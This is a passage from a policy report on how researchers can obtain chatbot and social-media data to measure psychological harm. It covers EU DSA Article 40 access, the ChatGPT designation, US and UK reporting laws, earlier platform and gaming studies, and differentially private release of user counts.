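A chatbot provider that copied these rules would give researchers accurate data on how intensively participants used the product. It would withhold the conversations and the flags, so researchers could link late-night use to depression but couldn't tell whether a participant had spent the night writing code or discussing suicide. The rule on closed accounts would be a particular problem because it would exclude people who delete their accounts after a delusional episode and people whose families close their accounts after a suicide.

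Each consent covers at most 30 days of records, either before or after the participant gives permission. To follow a delusion that developed over six months, a researcher would have to contact the participant at least five more times, and those who are getting worse may be the least likely to reply. Participants under 18 also need a parent's consent, which probably excludes many teenagers who hide their use from their parents.

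Researchers analyse the records in a secure environment run by CASD, a French data centre, for up to 15 months. Other academics can later check the results, but only three times per study, and they can't use the data to study new questions. Meta can refuse requests for additional variables on several grounds, including trade secrets and possible effects on its safety systems. Some of those grounds are reasonable, but no outside body decides whether Meta applies them fairly.

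The Center for Open Science expected the editorial board to invite five to seven full proposals, according to its *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research*. The timeline in the Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows 12 months for data collection, analysis and publication. Almost three years after the announcement, the Center lists four studies, at Stanford, Princeton, Carleton University in Canada and the University of Adelaide. None appears to have published results. Neither Meta nor the Center pays for the research, so teams have to find their own money and participants.

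Even when the results arrive, they won't include a denominator for Instagram as a whole. Carleton University, for example, is recruiting young adults in Canada who use Instagram every day. Its study may show how their use relates to their feelings, but Meta would still have to publish how many such users there are and how their use varies.

### What games companies shared

Researchers at the University of Oxford had more success with games companies. For *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski worked with Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America, which emailed players a survey invitation and supplied logs of how long the respondents had played. Among the 3,274 players in the analysis, those who had played more reported slightly higher well-being. This might be because playing improves people's mood or because people play more when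 they feel well.

For a second study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues persuaded seven publishers to share logs. They surveyed 38,935 players up to three times over six weeks so they could test whether changes in play came before changes in well-being. They found little or no effect in either direction. They estimated that an average player would have to play about ten more hours a day than usual to notice a difference in how they felt.

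The companies had no say over the analysis, and the researchers made data and code public, so these studies come closer to independence than the election project did. They also show that researchers can learn a lot from a few columns of playing times linked to a questionnaire, so a provider doesn't have to release everything it knows about its customers.

Their main weakness is that the participants may not have been typical players. In the first study, fewer than 2% of invited players responded, and in the second, many dropped out between questionnaires. Someone who had lost their job because of gaming might well have ignored an email from the publisher. The logs also covered only one game per player, so someone logged as playing for an hour could have spent the rest of the day playing other games.

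The average effect can also be close to zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. If heavy use lowered well-being by half a standard deviation in 1% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, and a simple trial would need more than a million people to detect the change. Studies like Oxford's would be a good way to find out whether chatbots make ordinary users lonelier, but they could not establish how often chatbots contribute to psychosis.

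Complete logs are more useful for testing a rule meant to change how much people play. In 2019, China limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play in China, using data from a games industry company, and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Such a study needs data on how playtime is distributed across a whole population, which no survey could have provided. But the data did not show players' ages, so adults who played as much as before could have hidden a fall in heavy play among children. A regulator testing a chatbot time limit for teenagers would face the same problem unless the provider broke down its usage data by age.

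### What British researchers are asking for now

The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, set up by the publicly funded programme Smart Data Research UK, tried to learn from this history by consulting researchers, regulators and campaigners for a year. Its interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (June 2026), gives the example of Born in Bradford, a long-running study of children's health. The study asks children how much time they spend online each day, but their answers don't show what they see there.

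The taskforce reported in September that researchers still face significant barriers and that no single route would meet all their needs, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026). The taskforce recommends three routes. Regulators should clarify when researchers may scrape public posts. Platforms and regulators should make data donation more standardised. The government should create an independent intermediary, established by law, to approve researchers, manage secure access and deal with the platforms on researchers' behalf.

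Such an intermediary could have prevented several of the failures above. With one in place, Twitter could not have ended access simply because its owner changed, and somebody other than Facebook could have checked whether the link dataset included everyone. But Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, acknowledges that an intermediary will take time to build, since nobody has yet settled its funding, governance or technical design. In 2025 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, told the government that research tools were disappearing and that scraping had become legally riskier. A year later, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce saw "little visible progress".

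Researchers outside Britain also have trouble getting data. NetLab UFRJ (a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro) and a centre at the University of Cambridge graded access to data on 15 platforms in the European Union, Britain and Brazil, and found it uneven and often limited. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a legal right to request some non-public data.

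Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who co-chairs the taskforce, attributes the lack of evidence on social media and mental health mainly to companies not sharing data. The past decade supports only part of this explanation. Without company data, researchers could not have examined heavy gaming across China or identified the small effect of leaving Instagram. But the Oxford teams had accurate logs and still couldn't say much about the few players most likely to be struggling. And the best evidence that leaving Facebook improves people's mood comes from randomly assigning people to leave, which researchers had already done once without the company's help.

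### How chatbots differ

Conversations with chatbots are private, so the taskforce's first route is closed. A researcher who lost access to Twitter's API could still read public posts one at a time, but there is no public stream of ChatGPT conversations to read or scrape. The nearest thing was in the summer of 2025, when journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results because users had ticked a box that made shared chats discoverable. OpenAI soon removed the option. Those conversations would have been a poor sample anyway, and many of the users probably didn't realise that strangers could read them.

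The text also matters more in research on chatbots than in research on social media. An analyst can learn something about a person's time on Instagram from the kinds of posts they viewed and the accounts they followed. With a chatbot, the person is exposed to the conversation itself, and timestamps show little about what it contained. But the text is more sensitive than most social media posts, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their friends.

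Private messages on social media are a closer comparison to chatbot conversations. *Unfiltered* (2025), a study of how teenagers discuss body image, used data from 195 Instagram accounts belonging to people aged 13 to 21. They downloaded their own records and gave the researchers 32,055 conversations containing more than seven million messages. Meta's pilot would have supplied the times of the messages these people sent, but not their text. The donors had agreed to take part, but the friends who wrote to them had not necessarily agreed. Consent is simpler for most chatbot conversations because they involve only one person, although users often write about relatives and partners who have no say.

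Data donation works better for chatbots than for social media, because a ChatGPT export contains both sides of the conversation, while a social media export may leave out much of what the feed showed.

Researchers can also question a chatbot directly, which has no real equivalent on Instagram, but they must follow the provider's terms of use. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All except xAI prohibited creating harmful content, including material about suicide or eating disorders. A psychologist who poses as a suicidal teenager to test a chatbot's replies may be trying to elicit such material. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted building systems that infer people's emotions, in rules aimed mainly at surveillance and policing. Researchers who use those companies' models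 to look for distress in donated chats may not know whether the rules apply to them, and a provider that decided they did could close their accounts, as Facebook did in 2021.

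## What access to chatbot data does the law now give researchers?

In the European Union, researchers can ask a regulator to make a large online company give them data. This right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, brought ChatGPT under these rules. American and British laws have so far focused on safeguards and on giving information to officials.

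### Public and non-public data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that reach more than 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". Article 40 gives researchers two ways to access these companies' data.

Under Article 40(12), researchers can obtain data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. They apply directly to the company and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. They don't have to belong to a university. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it made clear that companies can't reject researchers just for having no affiliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Snurblog, a media researcher's blog, reports that X has rejected about three-quarters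 of applications, while TikTok has approved about the same share.

This route offers little to anyone studying psychological harm from chatbots, because the conversations are private. ChatGPT's main public content is its custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others. Any registered user can find and open the published ones (Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026). A researcher could count the custom GPTs that are presented as therapists or romantic partners and test how they reply, but couldn't see other users' conversations with them.

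Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include session logs, account histories and classifier flags. Only vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project, can use this provision.

### From application to data

A project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess whether a company's measures against those risks work. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being and threats to the protection of minors among these risks. A study of delusions or self-harm linked to ChatGPT should therefore qualify, as long as it concerns people in the EU. A request for American teenagers' records would be hard to justify.

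The article sets seven conditions, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project and be able to secure the data. They must also show that the data and period they request are necessary and proportionate, use the data only to study systemic risks, and publish their results free of charge. *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that campaign groups can qualify if they do scientific research in the public interest.

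Two of these conditions could cause particular difficulty in research on chatbots, the first being independence. Coimisiún na Meán warns that applicants must demonstrate their independence and that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. Some of the researchers who know most about chatbots and delusions have received money from OpenAI, and might have to explain those grants when they ask for its data.

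Applicants must also show that they need the provider's data. If they could get the data elsewhere, they have to explain why that source would be inadequate, and thousands of people have already donated their ChatGPT histories. Applicants could reply that donors may not be typical users, but they would need to argue this in detail. A request for the full text of every European's conversations would almost certainly be rejected as disproportionate.

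The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on applications for data. For ChatGPT this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own national regulator, which can only give an initial opinion. If the Irish regulator approves the project, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the security conditions.

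The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Together with the DSA itself, it gives these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send a reasoned request | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
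| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Regulator and company | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Regulator and company | 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, the process would last 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A researcher who applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 could still be waiting at the end of August. The regulator can shorten the process by up to three months by refusing to take part in mediation.

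A company can ask for changes to a request only if it does not have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. Under the regulation, a company's commercial concerns may justify stricter security conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal.

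Users' privacy is not one of the two grounds. Conversations about mental health reveal some of the most sensitive information that EU data protection law covers, but the regulation gives companies a legal basis for sharing it with vetted researchers. OpenAI therefore couldn't refuse a request simply because the chats concerned people's health. The regulator must consider users' privacy when it sets the conditions of access, and may require researchers to work in a secure research environment.

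The rules would also prevent some of the problems researchers had with Facebook. Companies must supply the documents needed to understand the data, including changelogs, or dated records of changes. An outside team could use these to find out that a provider had altered its safeguards during a study. Companies also can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that would hinder the research.

Vetted access meets most of the requirements for independence. Researchers choose the question, analyse the data themselves and must publish their results. But the results are harder for others to check, because Coimisiún na Meán says that vetted researchers may not share the data with peer reviewers. Another team would have to apply for its own access to repeat the analysis, and the original team would have to apply again to answer a new question, add a colleague or keep its access for longer than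 the regulator had approved.

### Whether access reaches ordinary chats

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give data to vetted researchers. Hajdari notes that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot covered by these rules.

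The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA, which legislators completed in 2022, has no category for chatbots. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, about a third more than the 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025.

The law led OpenAI to publish these figures, which can serve as a denominator, but a poor one for psychological harm. They cover people who used web search, which ChatGPT often starts without being asked. They may therefore include someone who asked a single question about train times and leave out someone who wrote about their despair every night without triggering a search. The DSA also requires very large services to publish user numbers for each EU country at least every six months. Danish psychiatrists could compare the number for Denmark with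 the cases in their records, but it would be much more useful if OpenAI counted all its users.

More importantly, it is unclear whether researchers can get data about conversations that don't involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions, but compares it with Snapchat's designation, which covered social networking and not private messages. OpenAI could argue by analogy that it owes researchers data only about search.

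The Next Web also takes the narrow view. It argues that emotional dependency and addictive design arise in the conversational part of ChatGPT, which the designation does not cover. If that is right, researchers could study whether ChatGPT directs people to reliable health websites but not whether it encourages their delusions.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer an argument for wider access. Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function may be such a system. If it is, researchers could ask for data about ordinary conversations, because Article 40(4) lets them study the risks that Article 34 covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether this argument would succeed, but they think Article 34 would allow some scrutiny of how OpenAI designs the underlying model even if it didn't.

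Lorente and Gardhouse, writing before the designation, go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it does not search the web. They compare the knowledge stored in its model to a search engine's index, because the model was trained on a large part of the internet and can answer questions on almost any subject. On this view, every ChatGPT user should count towards the threshold of 45 million.

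That comparison is reasonable for factual questions. It is much less convincing when someone tells ChatGPT about a divorce and wants sympathy, because ordinary search engines offer nothing similar. The argument about related systems is stronger because it doesn't require every conversation to count as a search, only that the chat function be closely connected with search. In ChatGPT, the two share one window, one model and one conversation.

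They would also be hard to separate in practice. Suppose a user sends 200 messages in one night and ChatGPT searches the web for 20 of them. A researcher with access only to those 20 would see a tenth of the exposure, and might find a request for a crisis line's number without the conversation that led to it. If the next version of ChatGPT searched twice as often, the researcher would see 40 messages and might think the user had become more dependent, although their use had not changed.

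This is a good reason for regulators to include the whole conversation when a study needs it. OpenAI could reply that private conversations are far more sensitive than search queries, and that the Commission would have explicitly included them if it had meant to. The comparison with Snapchat supports OpenAI. However, Snapchat users choose between public posts and private messages, whereas ChatGPT users may not notice when the chatbot starts a search.

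Coimisiún na Meán will probably have to take the first position on this when a researcher asks for ordinary chats. Neither of the two grounds for changing a request covers a dispute about which parts of a service the law includes. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note from the Irish law firm Matheson, says that a company may need to bring a separate challenge if it believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all. Such a challenge could take much longer than the eight months above.

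### Chatbots outside the rules

ChatGPT's designation does not give researchers any right to data from Claude, Replika or other chatbots that the Commission has not designated. A chatbot may be covered, however, if its provider builds it into a designated service. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source distinguished ChatGPT from Grok, which is part of the social network X. Researchers might therefore obtain data about Grok's conversations on X even if they had no right to data from a separate Grok app.

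The threshold is also a poor guide to the risk of psychological harm, because it counts users and ignores how much each person uses the service. A companion app with 5 million users who each spend two hours a day on it would account for 10 million hours of use a day. A general chatbot with 50 million users who each spend five minutes a day on it would account for about 4 million hours, but only the general chatbot would be large enough for researchers to have a right to its data.

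Even a companion app with more than 45 million users might not qualify as a search engine, since many such apps don't need to search the web. The Commission could instead try to classify it as an online platform, meaning a service that stores what users provide and makes it public. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs meet this definition because users create them and others can find them. The same reasoning seems to apply to companion characters that users create and publish, but it would be harder to apply to an app where each person talks to a private companion.

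### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", but the regulation gives examples of what researchers can request. These examples were written mainly with social networks and online shops in mind, though several have close equivalents at a chatbot provider.

| Example in the regulation | Chatbot equivalent | What researchers could study |
|---|---|---|
| Profile information | Age and country on file | Rates of distress by age and country |
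| Each user's engagement history | Account history | Whether heavy use came before signs of distress |
| Content each user saw | Session logs | Whether the chatbot challenged or encouraged a delusion |
| Results of tests on new features | Comparisons of model versions | Whether a new version made distress more common |
| Content moderation systems and their changelogs | Classifier flags, the rules behind them and dates of changes | How many flags are wrong, and whether a trend is real |

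Researchers with all five would have almost everything a provider can contribute to measuring harm. Companies have argued for narrower definitions. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, studied ten submissions that companies and others made while the Commission was drafting the regulation. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, X objected to giving access to raw data, and Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they did not already have.

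If regulators accepted Booking.com and Amazon's definition, researchers might get the length and time of each ChatGPT conversation but not its text, much as in Instagram's pilot. The regulation's examples include the content each user saw, so this definition seems too narrow.

Meta's objection is more reasonable, and could affect research on chatbots even more. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania covers only one week. If a researcher asked for a yearly figure that OpenAI had never calculated, the company could say that the data did not exist. The researcher would be safer asking for each account's weekly flags and calculating the figure from those. If OpenAI had not kept the flags, the researcher would need the conversations themselves and permission to run a classifier on them.

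Some conversations will be deleted before researchers can get access to them. OpenAI keeps temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, for 30 days. The regulator's first decision alone can take 80 working days, so temporary chats from before the application would normally be gone by then. If people use this setting for their most private problems, researchers will miss the conversations that matter most for measuring psychological harm.

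Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold to help researchers decide what to request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and tools they already offered, while the fashion retailer Zalando listed a much wider range, including tests of new features. Researchers can request data that isn't in the catalogues, but an outsider who doesn't know what OpenAI's classifiers record will have trouble describing it precisely enough to satisfy the regulator. In *Seeing in the dark* (2026), Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for a broad reading of the access rules, which would help such researchers.

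### How the first applications fared

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch tried to use Article 40 on 17 February 2024, the day it expected the right to request data to take effect. It wanted data about chatbot use before that year's European Parliament elections. But the detailed rules were not ready, and regulators could not process applications for non-public data for another 20 months.

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes one of the first applications for data. On 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, they and a colleague asked for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team was two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of them had taken part in a trial of the procedure. They applied through the Dutch regulator. The Irish regulator rejected the application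 on 19 February 2026, finding that it did not meet five of the seven conditions.

Some of the reasons were formal. All three applicants were full-time university staff, but they had not proved that they worked for a research organisation because their documents were not in English or Irish. Those are the only languages the regulator accepts, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. More substantially, the regulator wanted more evidence of their independence and data security, a better justification for the data and periods requested, and a clearer account of how they would publish results without revealing personal data.

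Goanta and Iamnitchi say they treated their application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that a company might later challenge in court. They don't blame the regulator, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published guidance, so later applicants should do better. Under Irish law, refused applicants have 14 days to ask for a review (Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009)).

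By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media companies. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that regulators were still assessing them. The website had opened almost seven months earlier, and regulators normally have about four months to decide on an application.

Accounts from September 2026 conflict on whether any researchers had gained access to non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to that summary, regulators had not yet approved any applications for such data. But less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using this access to study Google's AI Overviews, the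 AI summaries that appear above search results.

AlgorithmWatch's own account supports Weller. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, from the week the rules took effect, the group says only that it has sent a request to the German regulator. Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the German regulator could assess the request but not grant it. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook a pending request for an approved one. Bruns also cites the DSA40 Collaboratory, which tracks applications, as evidence that a "few" researchers had succeeded. Those few probably include researchers who used any part of Article 40, including the easier route to public data.

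No researcher, then, had probably obtained non-public data under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026. The route may still work, since the procedure was less than a year old and a well-prepared team could address several of the known reasons for rejection. But researchers can't yet point to a case in which a company handed over sensitive records on a regulator's orders, and private conversations about mental health would be a difficult first test.

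The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It has already enforced the rules on public data, but slowly. It announced preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and took another 17 months to fine the company €120 million. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. By then, a provider might have replaced the model in question.

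Article 40 also lets the Commission and national regulators themselves demand data from a very large service to check whether it complies with the DSA. They can also require the service to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. They could ask OpenAI for the error rates of its distress classifiers and the number of users flagged each month. But they may use the data only for supervision, so outside researchers would not necessarily see it.

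### American laws on reporting

California requires chatbot companies to report more about psychological harm than most American states do. Under SB 243, signed in October 2025, operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office must publish the data.

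The law does not require companies to report how many users they have, so the count has no denominator. Two hypothetical companies show how misleading this could be:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals (reported) | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Users (not reported) | 1 million | 10 million |
| Referrals per 1,000 users | 20 | 5 |

Company B would look worse in the official figures, although it makes a quarter as many referrals per user. Even the rate would be hard to interpret, because Company B may have fewer users in distress or may fail to notice most of them. One person could also receive 30 referrals, and the law does not require companies to report how many different people received them.

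The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which might make their counts somewhat more comparable, but better detection would still raise a company's count. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal that companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide themselves. That number would have been a better measure of the product's behaviour, and relevant to the dispute over who raised the subject in Adam Raine's conversations.

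New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must detect when users show signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to crisis services, and remind people at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. They don't have to publish any figures. But to send the reminders on time, a company needs to know which conversations have lasted three hours, so it must collect at least some of the data on very long sessions that researchers lack.

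The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to provide much more. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking among other things how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Its staff can compare the companies' answers, but outside researchers don't get access to them, and the law limits what the FTC can publish about trade secrets and confidential business information.

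An FTC study can also take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would come out in mid-2029.

Some members of Congress have tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data. Under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, the National Science Foundation would have approved research projects and large platforms would have had to supply the data. Congress passed neither version. Both were written for services on which users share content with one another, so they probably would not have applied to chatbots that hold private conversations. The GUARD Act, a chatbot bill that senators introduced in October 2025, would have barred minors from using AI companions but would not have given researchers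 access to data.

The constitutional protection of free speech can also limit what an American access law makes companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated that protection by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court was concerned that companies would have to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required only the number of users, by age and hours of use, should be easier to defend because those are facts about the product. A requirement to report how many users were "emotionally dependent" might be harder to defend, since reasonable people disagree about what that means.

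American researchers may for now have a stronger legal claim to ChatGPT data in Ireland than in the United States. According to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk, vetted researchers don't need to be based in the EU. They would still have to study risks to Europeans and arrange a lawful transfer of any personal data. European conversations might be almost as useful as American ones for questions such as whether one model version encourages delusions more than another.

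### British powers that ministers have yet to use

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety, but researchers gain nothing until ministers write those regulations. They would have to settle many questions that the EU has already answered in its written rules, such as who approves researchers and on what grounds a company can object.

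The power applies only to services that the Online Safety Act 2023 regulates, and many chatbots may not qualify. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if, for example, it searches several websites or lets users share content with one another. That would include ChatGPT's search function, but not an app in which users only talk to an AI companion. The British government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Whether researchers could then obtain data from companion apps would depend on how Parliament worded the change.

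Ofcom can demand information from the services it regulates. When a coroner is investigating a child's death, Ofcom can use this power to ask a company how the child used its service. If coroners asked about chatbots after every suspected suicide of a child, they would produce a much less selective count than lawsuits do. To turn that count into a rate, Ofcom would have to find out how many children use each chatbot, and for how long.

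## How can user counts and rates be released without identifying anyone?

A coroner who counts deaths linked to a chatbot needs totals from the provider to calculate a rate. These include how many 16- and 17-year-olds used the chatbot in March and for how long. Exact totals can reveal who someone is even if they include no names. Suppose a provider reports that 20 users aged 13 to 17 in one region showed signs of suicidal planning, and another table shows that 19 of them were aged 13 to 16. Anyone can subtract to find that exactly one was 17, which may be enough to guess who it was in a small town.

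Hiding small numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company hides the remaining category, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised in 2025, define it by comparing two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. For every possible result:

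probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without the person's data

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) protects people better. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's data can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely.

This doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If statistics show that people who chat at three in the morning are often depressed, an employer might guess that an employee who does so is depressed. The employer could make the same guess even if the employee's own records had never been in the data.

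The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise. In the Laplace mechanism, the noise comes from a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and its spread depends on two things:

noise scale = sensitivity ÷ ε

Sensitivity here means the most one person can change the result, which differs from a classifier's sensitivity. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so with ε at 0.1 the scale of the noise is 1/0.1 = 10, as in a worked example in *Differential Privacy in Privacy-Preserving Big Data and Learning* (2021). The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 14.

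Noise of this size works because its probability falls by a factor of e^0.1 with each step of one person, or 10% of the scale, away from zero. Adding someone to the data moves the true count by one, so the probability of any published number changes by at most the same factor, as the definition requires.

The noise is the same size whatever the true count is, so it matters only when the count is small:

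| True number of users | Range that contains 95% of published figures | Error at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 560,000 | 559,970 to 560,030 | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 1,970 to 2,030 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 170 to 230 | 15% |
| 20 | −10 to 50 | 150% |

The top row is OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, 0.07% of 800 million. Noise would make no practical difference to that figure, and errors in the classifier are a far bigger problem. The bottom row is the kind of small count that noise made useless in Facebook's dataset of links.

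A provider should publish negative counts and explain them, even though a true count can't be negative. Replacing them with zero would push small counts upwards. If a hundred cells in a table were truly empty, changing their negative values to zero would leave them with an average of 5 users each, and they would add up to about 500 users when the true total is zero.

### What repeated releases cost

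Each new release reveals a little more about the same people. Under the simplest rule, called basic composition, the values of ε add up. A provider that published one count a week at ε = 0.1 would reach this total after a year:

52 × 0.1 = 5.2

Because ε is an exponent, the worst-case risk grows faster than ε does. Suppose someone believes there is a 0.07% chance that a neighbour is among the users with signs of psychosis. One release at ε = 0.1 could raise that estimate to 0.077% at most. A year of weekly releases could raise it to 11% in the worst case, in which the neighbour had signs every week and that person knew everything about all the other users.

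Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, though they call the right setting an open question. A provider publishing weekly could keep its total ε for the year to 1 by using 1/52 each week. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74 people instead of 14, which is only 0.013% of 560,000. Weekly publication therefore leaves large totals accurate but makes small ones even less usable. More advanced versions of differential privacy allow less noise when there are many releases, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee.

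Breaking a count down by age and country doesn't use more of the budget as long as each person falls into only one cell, but publishing counts for overlapping categories does. OpenAI's groups for psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional attachment overlap, so one person can change all three counts. A provider that publishes all three must either use three times the budget or add three times the noise.

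It also matters whether the guarantee protects a person or a single conversation. Near and Darais imagine a customer who bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sold in a month. A guarantee for each sale would hide whether the customer bought one more latte, but not that they bought hundreds. A guarantee for each conversation could likewise fail to hide that someone talked to a chatbot about suicide every night, so protection would be weakest for people who often have such conversations and have the most to hide.

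### Why hours need a cap

Hours of use are harder to publish than counts of people, because one person can change the total by much more than 1. *Differential Privacy Made Easy* (2022) defines the sensitivity of a sum as the difference between the highest and lowest values one person can have. An account that a program uses around the clock could reach nearly 720 hours in a 30-day month.

A provider might want to report average use for a small group of 500 users whose true average is 10 hours a month. With ε at 0.1 and no cap below the 720 hours in a 30-day month, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 10,200 hours. That is about 20 hours per user, twice the true average. If the provider first counted everyone above 100 hours as having exactly 100, the error would fall to 2.8 hours per user. With the same cap and a million users, it would be about five seconds per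 user.

The cap would make the average too low. If someone talks to a companion character for eight hours a day, or 240 hours a month, the provider would count only 100 of those hours. The average would leave out part of the use that worries researchers most.

A provider can publish a histogram that counts how many people fall into each band of use, with a top band for everyone above 100 hours. Each person is in only one band, so the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 14 people, however long the heaviest user stays online. A provider that also publishes an average should state the cap on hours counted per person and how many people exceeded it.

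### A minimum release

The table below sets out a minimum that would answer most of the epidemiological questions a provider can help with, without releasing any text.

| What the provider publishes | How it counts | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active users and person-time, by age band, country and month | People who wrote at least one message, and the number of days on which they did | How many people were exposed, and what is the rate of cases that hospitals and coroners have counted? |
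| Histogram of hours per user | Number of users in each band, from under one hour a month to over 100 | How many people use the chatbot heavily, and is that number growing? |
| Flagged users in each band of hours, with definitions and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity | People with at least one flag that month | How common are signs of distress after correction for errors, and do they become more common with heavier use? |
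| Recurrence across weeks | Number of users with flags in one week of the year, in two or three, and so on | Do a few people have lasting problems, or do many people have brief ones? |
| Model version | The version each person used most, with the dates of changes | Did the rate change after a new model or safeguard? |

None of these rows would prove that a chatbot caused anyone's distress, though the last would come closest if the provider assigned versions at random. The age bands would be only as accurate as the ages on file.

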